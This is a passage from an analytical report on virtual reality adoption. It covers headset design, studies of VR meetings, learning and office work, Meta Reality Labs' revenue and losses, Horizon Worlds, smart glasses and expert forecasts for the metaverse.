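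The design makes sense because Meta is selling the glasses as a cinema, a courtside seat and a workspace, and a film or a set of virtual monitors doesn't need to fill the wearer's whole view. Heaney expects the glasses to work best with the sides open, so that the wearer sees the real room around the picture. They will also run the Quest 3's games and apps, but Heaney thinks the experience will be far less immersive, and Bell (2026), in *Meta VR Glasses hands-on*, also called the glasses more portable but less immersive than a Quest. To make VR comfortable, Meta gave up some of the feeling of being inside the experience, which was the focus of Zuckerberg's 2021 letter. That is hard to reconcile with step 3 of the trajectory argument, in which the technology for immersion is one thing that keeps getting better.

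### Who pays for better headsets

Chips improve because people buy phones, games and AI services, whether or not anyone wants a headset. Wide lenses and variable focus have few uses outside headsets, so their progress depends on how much a few companies spend on them. Zhao credited the lenses in Boba 3 to ten years of investment by Meta. Zuckerberg was cutting back on VR in October 2026, as Quest sales fell. According to Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026), he told investors that Meta would slow its VR investment and "only ship new devices when we have major breakthroughs," and the company has announced no new Quest.

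According to the trajectory argument, better components lead to adoption. In optics, adoption also affects the components, because companies are less willing to pay for better lenses when few people buy their current headsets. Abrash left this out of his forecast of what engineers could achieve in five years, and assumed that somebody would want to manufacture it.

Apple has slowed down too. The Vision Pro it released in October 2025 had a faster chip and a more comfortable band, but the same $3,500 price and basic design. MacRumors' *New Vision Pro Headset* (2026) reports that Apple is considering four designs for a successor, including some that move components off the head as Meta's glasses do, and that the successor probably won't arrive before late 2028 or early 2029.

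## What experiments find when people work, learn and meet in virtual reality

The trajectory argument depends on the assumption that people will want immersion once headsets are good enough. Researchers have tested part of that assumption by giving people existing headsets and comparing the results with those from a monitor, a video call or an ordinary room.

### Media richness theory

Organizational communication researchers Richard Daft and Robert Lengel proposed media richness theory in 1986. They called a medium rich if it allows quick feedback, carries many cues at once (such as words, tone of voice and gestures), uses natural language and lets people address each other personally. Face-to-face conversation ranks highest, followed by calls and then written messages.

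Daft and Lengel argued that the best medium depends on how ambiguous the matter is, so the richest one is not always best. Two managers who disagree about what their problem is need a rich medium, because they have to notice and correct misunderstandings quickly. A manager who only wants to announce a meeting date does better with a note. The theory therefore predicts that immersion will help with some conversations but only make most routine ones more cumbersome.

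VR's place in this ranking is unclear. People in a virtual room can point at things, turn to a neighbor and hear voices from the right direction, none of which works well on a video call. But most headsets don't track the wearer's face, so avatars don't show the facial expressions that a webcam would.

Clegg's 2022 essay named live speech, a body and a shared setting as three lifelike qualities of the metaverse. ISPR's *New Meta essay explains the key role of presence* quotes a reply from the magazine UnHerd arguing that each of these qualities makes a medium more intrusive. An evening email from a demanding boss is unwelcome, but a summons to a virtual office would be much worse.

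### Meetings

In the same essay, Clegg wrote that his close team had met every week for several months in Horizon Workrooms, Meta's app for virtual meetings. He thought the meetings "feel much more human than talking to thumbnail faces on a laptop," largely because of the directional sound. A colleague in Milton Keynes seemed to sit three feet to his left, and when the man waved his arms in an argument, Clegg felt an urge to lean away.

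This anecdote comes from an interested party. Clegg's employer, Meta, sold the headset and ran the app, and the other people in the meetings were his colleagues. But researchers have measured the feeling of presence he described, along with what groups get done.

Streuber, Rogula and colleagues (2026), in *Remote collaboration in virtual reality induces physiological synchrony comparable to face-to-face interaction*, gave 69 people in groups of three a standard creativity test, listing as many uses as possible for an everyday object. Some groups sat around a table, some used a video call, and some met in VR as avatars made from their own photographs. Macchi and De Pisapia (2024), in *Virtual reality, face-to-face, and 2D video conferencing differently impact fatigue, creativity, flow*, ran a similar comparison with staff of a large Italian electricity company, most of them new to VR. The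 groups spent 20 minutes producing ideas and 20 minutes ranking the best ones. The paper reports 40 participants in one place and 56 in another.

| Average result | In person | Video | VR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas, Streuber and colleagues | 27.7 | 25.9 | 24.4 |
| Different kinds of idea, Streuber and colleagues | 10.9 | 8.0 | 9.3 |
| Feeling of being with the others, Streuber and colleagues | 5.5 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
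| Ideas, Macchi and De Pisapia | 16.2 | 15.6 | 16.8 |
| Absorption in the task, Macchi and De Pisapia | 5.1 | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| General tiredness, Macchi and De Pisapia | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.4 |

People in VR did not come up with significantly more ideas than people on video in either experiment. In the first, VR groups thought of more kinds of use, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.056). People in VR felt more strongly than people on video that they were in a shared place, but they did not feel significantly more together with their partners. Feeling together was central to Zuckerberg's 2021 letter, and people who met in person felt it significantly more than people in VR did.

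The best result for VR came from heart monitors. The variation in timing between heartbeats matched about as closely among people in VR as among people meeting in person, and less closely among people on video. Other research links such matching to group cohesion. The data give little support to Streuber and colleagues' conclusion that companies should prefer VR to video for creative and highly interactive work. Closer matching went with better creativity scores across the whole sample, but not within the VR groups. The researchers acknowledge that people on video may also have moved less. They analyzed the creativity scores as if 69 individuals had produced them, rather than 23 groups, which makes every difference look more certain than it is.

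Macchi and De Pisapia's VR groups were friendlier than their in-person groups. Observers counted an average of 97 positive reactions per VR meeting, compared with 75 in person, and VR meetings also had fewer negative reactions. Part of the difference may come from the fun of trying VR together for the first time.

TNO (2024), a Dutch research organization, found no significant difference in the quality of work between meetings in person, on video and in headsets. Participants enjoyed the headset meetings significantly more than the video meetings, but many were eager to try the technology and the sessions were short. *Shall we meet in VR*, a thesis from the London School of Economics, reports that groups in VR performed worse than groups on video, probably because of technical faults and unfamiliarity with VR.

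VR did better at bringing a stranger into a group. In *Breaking the Familiarity Bias* (2025), two people got to know each other before a third joined them to compare job candidates. Newcomers who joined in Horizon Workrooms felt closer to their teammates than those who joined in person, probably because the avatars made everyone slightly unfamiliar. The experiment did not test video calls, which might have had the same effect.

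### Lessons and training

Makransky, Terkildsen and Mayer tested whether presence helps people learn. In *Adding immersive virtual reality to a science lab simulation causes more presence* (2019), 52 university students worked through a simulated laboratory in a headset or on a desktop screen. Students felt far more present in the headset but learned less. The difference in learning was 0.80 standard deviations, so the average desktop student did better than about 79% of the headset students. Brain recordings suggested that the headset imposed a heavier mental load.

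Parong and Mayer (2018), in *Learning Science in Immersive Virtual Reality*, found much the same with a biology lesson. Students who clicked through a slideshow scored higher than students in VR, though the VR students were more interested and motivated. In a second experiment with the same headset, students learned more from the VR lesson when they stopped to summarize each part. The usual explanation is that a vivid scene distracts learners with details irrelevant to the lesson. If so, sharper displays might distract them more.

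*The Impact of Virtual Reality Immersion on Learning Outcomes* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent experiment in which 64 students watched two five-minute lessons filmed with a 360-degree camera, one on thyroid disease and one on cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). Half watched in a headset and half watched flat video on a monitor. The headset group learned significantly more from both lessons, with large effects, and found the thyroid lesson less mentally demanding.

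This was a clean test of immersion, because neither group could interact with anything and both saw the same teacher. The two results are compatible if a headset helps people attend to a short, simple lesson but gets in the way when they also have to operate a complicated simulation. But Yu and colleagues chose only students who had never used VR, so novelty may have held their attention for five minutes. Their questionnaire also tested only knowledge of CPR, not whether the students could perform it.

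The case for headsets is stronger in lessons on physical procedures. In *Motivational and Cognitive Benefits of Training in Immersive Virtual Reality*, Makransky, Borre‐Guude and Mayer (2019) taught laboratory safety to 105 first-year engineering students with a printed manual, a desktop simulation or a headset. The groups did about equally well on a test of facts, but the headset group dealt with safety problems in a real laboratory better than the group that had read the manual.

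Headsets may also help people learn to solve spatial problems. Yu and colleagues cite an experiment on relative motion in which students using headsets and students using desktops both understood the concept, but the headset group was better at solving two-dimensional problems. They also cite successful training in how to use a fire extinguisher, and a study of aviation safety in which headsets had no advantage over desktop simulations.

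Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, find that virtual reality improves learning modestly overall. *The Potential of Immersive Virtual Reality to Enhance Learning*, a summary from the Technical University of Munich, reports an advantage of 0.54 standard deviations over traditional teaching and 0.30 over other computer-based teaching. Much of the benefit over traditional teaching therefore seems to come from using a computer. An advantage of 0.30 puts the average VR student ahead of about 62% of students taught with other computer-based methods.

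*Effects of virtual reality-based simulation education for nursing students* reports a knowledge gain of 0.32 across 14 studies. The gain was significant for simulations on ordinary screens (0.43) but not for immersive ones, although the difference between the two was too uncertain to show that either worked better. Lessons based on a clinical situation raised knowledge by 0.66, while lessons in a particular skill did not raise it significantly. That last result is only weak evidence against practicing skills in VR, because knowledge tests are a poor measure of hands-on ability.

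The best case for immersion is therefore practicing tasks that are dangerous, expensive or rare, such as surgery or firefighting. There is a market for this, but it involves few hours of use. A nurse who practices an emergency in a headset a few times a year needs a training device that a hospital can share among hundreds of staff.

### A working week in a headset

Meta, Apple and others also want people to do ordinary office work in headsets. For *Quantifying the Effects of Working in VR for One Week* (2022), Biener, Kalamkar and colleagues had 16 university employees do their own jobs for five eight-hour days in a Quest 2 and another five at a desk. Half began with the headset. To make the comparison fair, they matched the size and resolution of the virtual screen to a 24-inch monitor and used the same model of keyboard for both.

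| Average over the week | Desk | VR |
|---|---|---|
| Workload (0 to 100) | 34.4 | 46.5 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 73.9 | 54.7 |
| Self-rated productivity (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| Frustration (1 to 7) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Typing speed (words a minute) | 46.9 | 43.1 |
| Length of a break (minutes) | 7.4 | 10.3 |
| Simulator sickness score | 9.2 | 34.3 |

These differences are large for such a small group. The change from desk to headset accounted for 46% of the variation in workload and 62% of the variation in sickness, leaving aside variation from other measured causes. Thirteen of the 16 participants preferred the desk. Typing speed was affected least, which suggests that people could still do the work but found it more tiring and unpleasant.

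The comparison leaves out the main advantage of VR for office work, which is that a headset can surround the user with screens of any size. The researchers did this deliberately to isolate the drawbacks of wearing the headset. The result is best read as the disadvantage that a virtual office has to make up for with some benefit that a monitor lacks.

VR may help people concentrate. Nine of Biener's 16 participants liked being cut off from their surroundings because it helped them focus. *Apple Vision Pro* (2026), a review of studies of that headset, describes an experiment in which people working alone ignored distractions better in more immersive settings. But three of Biener's participants found it "a bit scary" not to know who was nearby, and one said he had "45 minutes of high performance and then 3 hours of headache." All 16 could imagine using VR for some work, for a limited time or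 in a better headset.

### Motion sickness

The sickness scores come from a questionnaire on which people rate symptoms such as nausea, headache and eyestrain. Researchers often call a score above 20 bad, though that threshold comes mostly from military simulators and some dispute its use for VR. A normal working day at a desk also causes headaches and tired eyes, and it scored 9.2, but the headset added 25 points to that.

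People's reactions to VR vary widely, which averages don't show. Two more people dropped out on the first day of the VR week. One had regular migraines, and the weight of the headset triggered one. The other felt anxious, nauseated and disoriented after about two hours. Biener and colleagues also mention an earlier case study in which two people wore headsets for 12 hours without a break and reported only mild symptoms, and an eight-hour study in which women's eyes tired more than men's, possibly because the women had less experience of VR.

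*Comparing Pass-Through Quality of Mixed Reality Devices* (2025) measured sickness in people who read and solved puzzles while viewing the real room through a headset's cameras. The average sickness score was 9.7 for the Apple Vision Pro, 12.7 for the Quest 3 and 19.4 for the Varjo XR-3, an older professional headset with a very sharp central image. Scores also varied widely among people using the same headset. The standard deviation for the Quest 3 was 7.0, so if the scores followed a bell curve, about one person in six scored below 6 and one in six above 19. The gap between those two groups is several times the 3-point difference between the Quest 3 and Vision Pro averages. The tasks were short and kept the real room in view, so the scores are weak evidence of how people would feel during a full week in a virtual office.

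The spread matters most for meetings, because a meeting medium has to suit everyone invited. If 3% of people can't tolerate a headset for an hour, the chance that at least one member of a team of eight can't take part is 1 − 0.97⁸, or about 22%. A team with such a member will probably go back to video for everyone, including those who liked VR.

### Novelty and practice

Most of these experiments put beginners in a headset for less than an hour, which could bias the results in either direction. Beginners may enjoy VR because it is new, or do badly because they haven't learned to use it. John Carlson and Robert Zmud argued in 1999 that people find a medium richer as they gain experience with it. If this holds for VR, short studies would underrate it.

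The best evidence comes from two Stanford courses that met in VR for eight weeks. In *People, places, and time*, Han, Miller and colleagues (2023) followed 81 students in the first course and 137 in the second, who joined weekly discussions in headsets from wherever they were. In both courses, students came to feel more strongly that their avatar's body was their own. In the first, they also felt increasingly that they were in the same room as their classmates, and their ratings rose by about 0.07 a week from 5.2 on a seven-point scale.

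The results for enjoyment are less clear. In Han and colleagues' statistical model, enjoyment rose during the first course, but the raw averages were about 3.6 out of 5 in both the first week and the last, with a dip in between. In the second course, ratings of pleasure and excitement fell steadily, although the students saw a new virtual setting every week. Students enjoyed spacious settings more than cramped ones. Presence therefore seems to last better than enjoyment once the novelty wears off. All of these students had signed up for a course about VR, and no group took the same course in a classroom or on video, so the results can't show whether VR was a better way to teach it.

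In the working-week study, eye fatigue decreased faster in VR than at the desk, and five participants said they had got used to the headset. People may need more than a week to adapt fully. For *Long-Term Experiences From Working with Extended Reality in the Wild* (2025), Biener, Winston and colleagues interviewed ten people who had used an Apple Vision Pro regularly for at least six months. These users said that the headset could make them more productive and that they had adapted to wearing it. The researchers found them through online groups for Vision Pro owners, so people who had returned the headset or stopped using it had little chance of being included. The interviews show that some people can work happily in a headset for months, but they don't show how common this is.

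### What better hardware would fix

Weight and pressure on the face were the most common complaint in the working-week study, from 11 of 16 participants, and the headset's weight contributed to both dropouts. Meta's 2027 glasses should remove much of that problem. Higher resolution would make text easier to read, and better software alone could fix several other annoyances, such as a keyboard that vanished from view or hand movements that triggered commands by accident. Sickness scores were lower with the Vision Pro than with the Varjo, which suggests that newer designs reduce sickness, although sharper displays alone evidently do not. Eye strain is less certain to improve, because no large company yet sells a headset with variable focus.

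Face and eye tracking could narrow the gap between VR and meeting in person. Streuber and colleagues expect it would also widen VR's lead over video. That is plausible, since an avatar's clearest disadvantage against a webcam picture is its missing facial expressions, and the Vision Pro already tracks faces for its 3D personas.

Other problems have little to do with hardware. The ten experienced Vision Pro users complained that the device had too few apps made for it, was hard to fit into the way they already worked and could be customized only in limited ways. In a forum post the researchers collected, one owner said that putting on the headset felt too much like a serious commitment. A better display wouldn't help a student who is distracted by an elaborate virtual laboratory and needs a simpler lesson, or someone who would rather answer a message tomorrow.

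A headset as light as glasses and as sharp as a monitor would remove the extra 12 points of workload and 25 points of sickness, and would then be about as good as the desk. For office workers to replace the desk with a headset, it would have to be better by enough to justify buying it, and these experiments barely address whether it would be. The evidence for such an advantage is strongest for rehearsing physical tasks and much weaker for everyday meetings and office work.

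## What people bought and used, 2021 to 2026

Sales and user counts show whether people will pay for a headset and keep using it, while experiments show how they react when a researcher hands them one. The fullest record comes from Meta, which bet more publicly on the metaverse than any other large company.

### What Meta earned and spent

Reality Labs, a division of Meta, sells Quest headsets, software for them and smart glasses. It also funds research on devices that may be years away. In its results for the end of 2021, Meta reported the division separately from its social networks, with yearly figures going back to 2019. The table continues that series, in billions of dollars.

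| Period | Revenue | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.50 | 4.50 |
| 2020 | 1.14 | 6.62 |
| 2021 | 2.27 | 10.19 |
| 2022 | 2.16 | 13.72 |
| 2023 | 1.90 | 16.12 |
| 2024 | 2.15 | 17.73 |
| 2025 | 2.21 | 19.19 |
| January to September 2026 | 1.28 | 12.78 |

Reality Labs lost $89.7 billion from the start of 2021 to September 2026, on revenue of $12.0 billion. Press totals are higher because they start one quarter earlier. *Reality Labs Lost $4.62 Billion in Q2* (Whitfield, 2026) reports losses of roughly $88 billion from late 2020 to June 2026, and extending that count to September gives $91.8 billion. Counting from 2019 gives $100.9 billion.

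Revenue is a better guide to adoption than losses, since part of the spending goes to products that nobody can buy yet. In early 2022 UploadVR pointed out that the division's revenue had roughly doubled two years in a row, with strong sales of the Quest 2 headset at the end of 2021. Zuckerberg renamed the company during that period. Revenue in 2025 was $2.2 billion, slightly less than in 2021, whereas doubling every year would have brought it to about $36 billion. The two years of growth started from a small base and coincided with a pandemic that kept people at home, so they were a poor guide to later revenue, like the year of eightfold growth in video views behind Facebook's "all video" forecast.

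Meta's spending kept rising anyway. Reality Labs' loss equaled 18% of the operating income from Meta's apps in 2021. The share rose to 32% in 2022, when Meta reported lower profits from the apps, and was back to 19% in 2025 (Meta, 2026). App profits could therefore cover the division's losses whether or not headsets sold. Kulasooriya and colleagues had treated the $10 billion that Meta put into the metaverse in 2021 as a force bringing about the immersive internet. From 2021 to September 2026 Reality Labs spent about $102 billion, and its yearly revenue never returned to the 2021 level.

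Output Lag reports that revenue fell 6% to $443 million in the third quarter of 2026 because of lower Quest sales, and the loss was $4.13 billion. The comparison exaggerates the decline because retailers had stocked up on Quest headsets ahead of the holidays a year earlier, which raised revenue for that quarter, according to UploadVR. Adding the half-year figures in Meta (2026) gives revenue of $1.28 billion for the first nine months of 2026, about 2% more than in the same months of 2025. Sales were nearly flat because growth in glasses offset a decline in headsets.

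Meta expects the division to lose $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026 and about $15 billion in 2027. The 2026 forecast implies a loss of $5.2 billion to $6.2 billion in the last quarter of the year. Zuckerberg slowed VR investment to put "personal superintelligence" first, so some of the retreat reflects the cost of AI rather than the demand for headsets. 杨 (2026) reports in *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* that Meta's capital spending was $34.9 billion in the third quarter and its free cash flow was negative $2.1 billion. A company in that position would look for savings even in a division doing moderately well.

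### How many headsets

Meta doesn't regularly publish headset sales, so the counts come from market research firms and leaks. One of those firms, IDC, estimated that manufacturers shipped 11.2 million VR and AR headsets worldwide in 2021, almost twice as many as the year before, and that 78% of them were Quest 2s. Shipments fell to 8.8 million in 2022, and IDC reported a further 23.5% drop in 2023, which leaves about 6.7 million. Counterpoint Research, which counts only VR headsets, found that shipments fell 12% in 2024 and another 14% in the first half of 2025.

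The two firms' estimates can't be combined into one series, but they agree on the direction. They also fit Meta's accounts reasonably well. The Verge reported in early 2023 that a Meta executive had told staff the company had sold nearly 20 million Quest headsets in all. Reality Labs took in $6.1 billion from 2019 to 2022, or about $300 per headset, close to the price of a Quest 2.

The same arithmetic gives a rough upper limit on headset sales since 2021. If the division's $12.0 billion in revenue had all come from $300 headsets, Meta would have sold 40 million. The limit could be nearer 50 million because retailers keep part of the price, but the revenue also includes glasses, games and more expensive headsets, so the real number is lower. In 2021, Zuckerberg hoped the metaverse would reach a billion people within a decade. More than half of that decade has passed, and 50 million headsets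 would cover 5% of the target, even if every one were still in use and no household owned two.

Price explains some of the decline. Meta raised the Quest 2 from $299 to $399 in August 2022, and the Quest 3 went from $500 at its 2023 release to $600 in 2026. But the Quest 3S arrived in October 2024 at $300, with a faster chip than the Quest 2, and revenue, including glasses, rose only 3% the next year. IDC estimated that Apple shipped about 390,000 Vision Pros in 2024, and few people expected more at $3,500 each.

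### Horizon Worlds

Meta's plan required people to spend time together in virtual worlds as well as buy headsets. For this, Meta built Horizon Worlds, where users appear as avatars, play games and make their own worlds. It opened to adults in the United States and Canada in December 2021.

By February 2022 Meta counted 300,000 monthly users across Horizon Worlds and its companion app for live events, ten times as many as three months earlier. In October The Wall Street Journal, citing internal documents, reported that Horizon Worlds had fewer than 200,000. Meta had lowered its year-end goal from 500,000 to 280,000. Most visitors did not come back after the first month.

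That last finding is the most damaging because these people already owned a headset and the app was free, so neither the price nor the effort of buying a device kept them away. Horizon's 200,000 monthly users equaled about 1% of the nearly 20 million headsets sold. Some of those headsets were no longer in use, and Horizon was not available in every country, but even a generous allowance for both raises the share to only a few percent. Vishal Shah, a manager on the project, wrote to staff that autumn that even the people building Horizon were hardly using it.

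Meta responded by bringing Horizon to devices people already used. It began releasing phone and web versions in 2023, and the phone version gradually became the main one.

### The test Bosworth set

In November 2024 Andrew Bosworth, who runs Reality Labs, wrote a memo to his staff titled "2025: The Year of Greatness," which Road to VR printed in full in *2025 is a ‘Make or Break’ Year for Meta’s XR Ambitions*. Bosworth asked for higher sales, retention and engagement "across the board but especially in MR," or mixed reality, in which headsets blend virtual objects with a camera view of the room. He wrote that the phone version of Horizon Worlds "absolutely has to break out" for the division's long-term plans to have a chance, and that the year would probably decide whether the effort would go down as "the work of visionaries or a legendary misadventure."

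This statement is unusually useful because an insider made it in advance, set a deadline, and was writing for readers he had no reason to reassure. However, he didn't define "break out" with a number, and a memo meant to motivate employees may overstate what is at stake.

Reality Labs' revenue rose only from $2.15 billion in 2024 to $2.21 billion in 2025, although Meta says that sales of its glasses more than tripled. Any plausible figure for glasses revenue implies that revenue from everything else fell. For illustration, if glasses brought in $200 million in 2024 and three times as much in 2025, the fall was about 17%. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, told investors in October 2025 to expect the growth in glasses to be "more than offset by the headwinds to the Quest headsets" in the last quarter of the year, and Reality Labs' revenue fell 12% that quarter.

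Whether Horizon broke out on phones is harder to judge, since Meta has published no total for its users. In January 2026 Zuckerberg was still talking about hundreds of millions of people as something to come. That month, GamesBeat's *Meta reports $19.2 billion in losses for its Reality Labs “metaverse” division* reports, Meta laid off about 10% of the division's staff, by estimates more than 1,000 people, and closed three VR studios. They were Armature, Sanzaru and Twisted Pixel, which had made some of the best-known Quest games. In February Meta also shut Workrooms, the meeting app that Nick Clegg had praised in 2022 for making his weekly meetings feel human. (The company's much larger layoff in May, about 8,000 people, covered all of Meta, so it is weak evidence about VR.)

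A company whose app had just broken out would not normally begin the next year this way. But Meta kept the phone version and put more resources into it, which suggests that it saw some growth there. Horizon does not appear to have broken out in any ordinary sense by the end of 2025, and Meta then appears to have given up Bosworth's long-term plans for the phone app to lead people to the headset.

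### The end of Horizon in VR, and the partial reversal

In February 2026 Meta said it would separate Horizon Worlds from the Quest platform and develop it almost exclusively for phones. In March it said it would remove the app from the Quest store by the end of that month and from headsets on June 15, after which people could visit its worlds only on a phone.

Headset users protested, and within days Bosworth called off the full closure planned for June 15. He said on Instagram that Meta would keep Horizon Worlds working in VR for existing games, for the sake of the fans who had written in. People with a Quest can still enter the older worlds, but Meta is going ahead with its shift to phones and building new worlds for them.

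Meta's metaverse product has therefore changed substantially, but reports that Meta "shut down the metaverse" in 2026 are wrong. The product, which Meta built to show what a headset was for, is now mainly a phone app. It competes there with games that people already play, and it no longer gives anyone much reason to buy a Quest.

### Smart glasses

The division's success has been the glasses that Meta makes with the eyewear company EssilorLuxottica under the Ray-Ban and Oakley brands. Most models have a camera, speakers, microphones and an AI assistant, but no display. EssilorLuxottica said it sold more than 7 million pairs of these glasses in 2025, which is more than the estimate above for all manufacturers' headset shipments in 2023.

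Growth slowed sharply in 2026. EssilorLuxottica's *Chiffre d'affaires T3* (2026) reports 20% growth in third-quarter wearables revenue at constant exchange rates. The category also includes Nuance Audio glasses for people with hearing loss, so revenue from AI glasses alone could have grown faster or slower. *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries*, a Reuters report published by KSL, confirms that sales of the Ray-Ban glasses had slowed since earlier in the year.

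One quarter is too short to establish a trend, and buyers may have been waiting for new models or for Google's glasses, due by the end of 2026. Still, at 20% annual growth, sales take almost four years to double, which is too slow for Zuckerberg's expectation that most glasses will be AI glasses within several years. Some of the resistance also comes from privacy concerns, which better components won't remove and smaller cameras make worse. Analysts list privacy among investors' worries about the business, and according to EconoTimes' *EssilorLuxottica Reports 20% Wearables Growth as Privacy Scrutiny Builds* (2026), the European Data Protection Board has recommended clearer signals that a pair of glasses is recording.

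The glasses fit the trajectory argument poorly. They sold because they were cheap, looked normal and did a few simple things, and they added no immersion. The progression from text to photos to video would not have led anyone to predict sunglasses with a speaker as the next step.

### Roblox and Fortnite

Demand for shared 3D worlds on ordinary screens is very large. Roblox, where users play games made by other users, averaged 49.5 million daily users in the last quarter of 2021. It averaged 151.5 million in the third quarter of 2025 and 144 million in the fourth. Fortnite drew 44.7 million players on a single day in November 2023. Horizon Worlds reportedly had far fewer monthly users in 2022 than Roblox now has daily.

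Roblox tripled in size while headset shipments shrank, and better technology contributed little to its growth. Much of the growth in 2025 came from a few hits, including Grow a Garden, a simple cartoon game in which players plant seeds and sell the crops. More than 20 million people played it at once that summer, and it could run on phones that were several years old. This is evidence against the view that people are waiting for more realistic worlds, and it fits the earlier finding that neither processors nor bandwidth was holding back the popular ones.

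The figures support Tim Sweeney's version of the metaverse much better than Zuckerberg's, though not completely. In March 2026 Epic laid off more than 1,000 people, which Sweeney blamed on a decline, starting in 2025, in the time people spent in Fortnite, one of the two leading examples of an emerging metaverse. Such declines are normal for a game because players move on, but use of a successor to the internet should not depend on the quality of the current season's content.

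Roblox has a young audience, so its popularity is weak evidence about how adults will shop or hold meetings. Sweeney's prediction also requires people to do much more in these worlds than play. Fortnite's first big concert, by the DJ Marshmello in February 2019, drew more than 10 million players, but daily user counts don't separate concerts from matches or idle time. The share of time or spending that goes to something other than games would be a better measure, but neither company reports it.

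### What the counts leave out

Shipments measure what retailers order, so the Quest stocking of autumn 2025 moved revenue from one quarter to another without adding users. Monthly user counts can include people who opened an app once by accident. Meta also chooses which numbers to release. It announces that glasses sales have tripled but gives no count for headsets or Horizon. The missing counts may suggest poor results, but they are weaker evidence than published low figures would be.

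Sales figures record choices among the products on offer. They don't show how many people would buy a headset with the weight of sunglasses and a view as wide as the eye's, because nobody sells one. Evans's comparison with the mobile phone of the early 2000s applies here, since an analyst could have learned very little about 2012 from sales of data plans in 2002. The data also don't record people's reasons, such as whether owners stopped using a Quest because they got headaches, ran out of games or had no friends with a headset.

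### Wrong idea, too early, or badly done

Observers have explained the disappointing numbers in three ways: most people don't want to spend much time in immersive worlds, the hardware is not good enough yet, or Meta bungled a sound idea.

Horizon's failure was at least partly Meta's doing. Bosworth complained in his memo of "design by committee," and wrote that Meta's smaller teams often went faster and got better results than its generously funded ones. A small outside studio also did better on Meta's own Quest headset. Its social VR game Gorilla Tag, in which players run on their hands like apes, had earned more than $100 million by mid-2024, so a social world on a Quest could find an audience.

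Meta's poor execution does not explain why the whole headset market shrank. Apple also sold few headsets, despite a different design, a different audience and a far better reputation for finished products, although its high price makes the comparison unfair. Of the five social VR platforms that Cheng and colleagues measured in 2022, Microsoft closed AltspaceVR in 2023 and Mozilla closed Hubs in 2024. Meta's management did not cause those closures, but the small number of headsets in use may have contributed, and Meta, with most of the market, bears some responsibility for that.

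It is harder to tell whether the idea was wrong or just too early. If it was too early, sales should rise as headsets improve. They did not rise between the Quest 2 and the Quest 3, despite sharper displays and a faster chip. But the two headsets weighed about the same, and their field of view was hardly wider than that of the 2016 Rift. Weight and field of view may matter most, and because they barely improved, five years of flat sales have barely tested the claim that better hardware would attract people. The claim could still be true, but there is very little evidence for it so far.

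Three kinds of data would help to separate the explanations.

| Data | If few people want immersion | If the hardware came too early | If Meta did it badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of buyers still using a headset after a year, by model | Low for every model | Higher for each lighter, more comfortable model | Low for Meta's, higher for rivals' |
| Share of their Roblox time that Quest owners spend in the headset | Small, and stays small | Small now, growing with better headsets | Large, since Meta didn't make the worlds |
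| Sales of rival headsets at similar prices | Weak | Weak until the hardware improves | Strong |

The Roblox figure would be especially informative. The app has run on the Quest since 2023, so its players can enter the same worlds with the same friends on a phone or in a headset. If people who own both nearly always pick the phone, the reason can't be the headset's price or the quality of Meta's worlds. It could still be comfort, so the trend across headset models matters as much as the level. Meta holds the first set of data and Roblox the second, and neither has published them.

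Meta's 2027 glasses weigh a fifth as much as a Quest 3, an abrupt change in one of the neglected qualities. Because they cost $1,300, weak sales would be compatible with all three explanations. We would learn more from how many buyers still wear them a year later, and whether they use them to meet other people or to watch films alone.

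## Expert surveys and market forecasts

In 2021 and 2022, researchers asked experts how many people would use the metaverse, and banks and consultancies estimated how much it would be worth. These forecasts support step 4 of the trajectory argument, that the move into immersive 3D will come, only if the forecasters had evidence other than the trend.

### The Pew and Elon canvass

Pew Research Center and Elon University asked people who work on or study technology whether, by 2040, at least half a billion people worldwide would or would not use a refined, well-functioning and "truly fully-immersive" metaverse in their daily lives. *The Metaverse in 2040* (Anderson and Rainie, 2022) reports that 54% said they would and 46% said they would not.

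Zuckerberg hoped to reach a billion people by 2031. The experts judged a statement about half a billion people by 2040, and they still split almost evenly. The statement was stricter than his hope in one respect, because it required full immersion.

Pew Research Center emailed invitations to more than 10,000 people and encouraged them to share the link. Only 624 people answered at least one question, so the response rate was at most about 6%. Invitees included people at Meta, Epic Games, Nvidia and Roblox as well as academics and officials, but people from industry do not seem to have dominated the replies. Of the 408 people who gave their main area of interest, 35% were professors or teachers and 6% were entrepreneurs or business leaders. Pew called the exercise nonscientific and warned that the results describe only the people who answered.

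The 54% is also easy to misread as a probability. It is the share of respondents who chose the first statement, so if every respondent had put the chance at 55%, the result would have been 100%. The question combined several conditions, so someone who expected a billion people to wear AR glasses every day, but few to want full immersion, had no good answer. Before answering, respondents read that recent advances had inspired "tens of billions of dollars in investments" and predictions that the metaverse was the future of the internet, along with a sentence about risks to health, safety and privacy.

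### What the two sides argued

The written answers are more useful than the percentages. WRAL TechWire reports that 367 people explained their choice, and Anderson and Rainie list the five most common reasons on each side.

People who expected the metaverse to arrive most often pointed to profit, which was already drawing large investments. They also thought that many more people would find it useful every day, that 18 years was long enough to build the technology, that the pandemic had raised demand, and that it had many attractive uses, such as remote medical procedures. Edward Baig, a longtime technology reporter for *USA Today*, asked how something that attracted so much money could fail to affect everyday life. But money and technology determine only what companies can offer. The pandemic raised demand, though Reality Labs' revenue stopped growing after 2021.

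Some doubters thought the technology would still be too clumsy in 2040. Most of their other reasons concerned demand. They expected people to see little use for immersion in daily life, to prefer the real world, or to object to companies and governments watching them in virtual spaces. Dave Karpf, who studies media at George Washington University, agreed in a reply that Pew Research Center published that VR hardware and software had become much better. He argued that success should be close if poor products had caused the earlier failures, but that better products would fail too if most people have little desire for games and meetings that feel "more physically embodied." He noted that the most successful VR games were still far less popular than the world's top games.

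Karpf had pointed out that the trajectory argument rests on an unstated premise, that only technology is missing. The economist William Lehr doubted that premise for different reasons. He thought the vision was important but 2040 was too soon, and he expected public policy and early choices that are hard to reverse to be bigger limits than technical problems.

Many respondents expected AR to become more popular than VR, which they thought would appeal mainly to gamers and to some businesses, hospitals and schools. They were right that people would rather keep the real world in view, since smart glasses now outsell headsets. But most of the glasses people buy have no display and add no images to that view, so the respondents have so far been mostly wrong about what people would want added.

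### How to reach a trillion dollars

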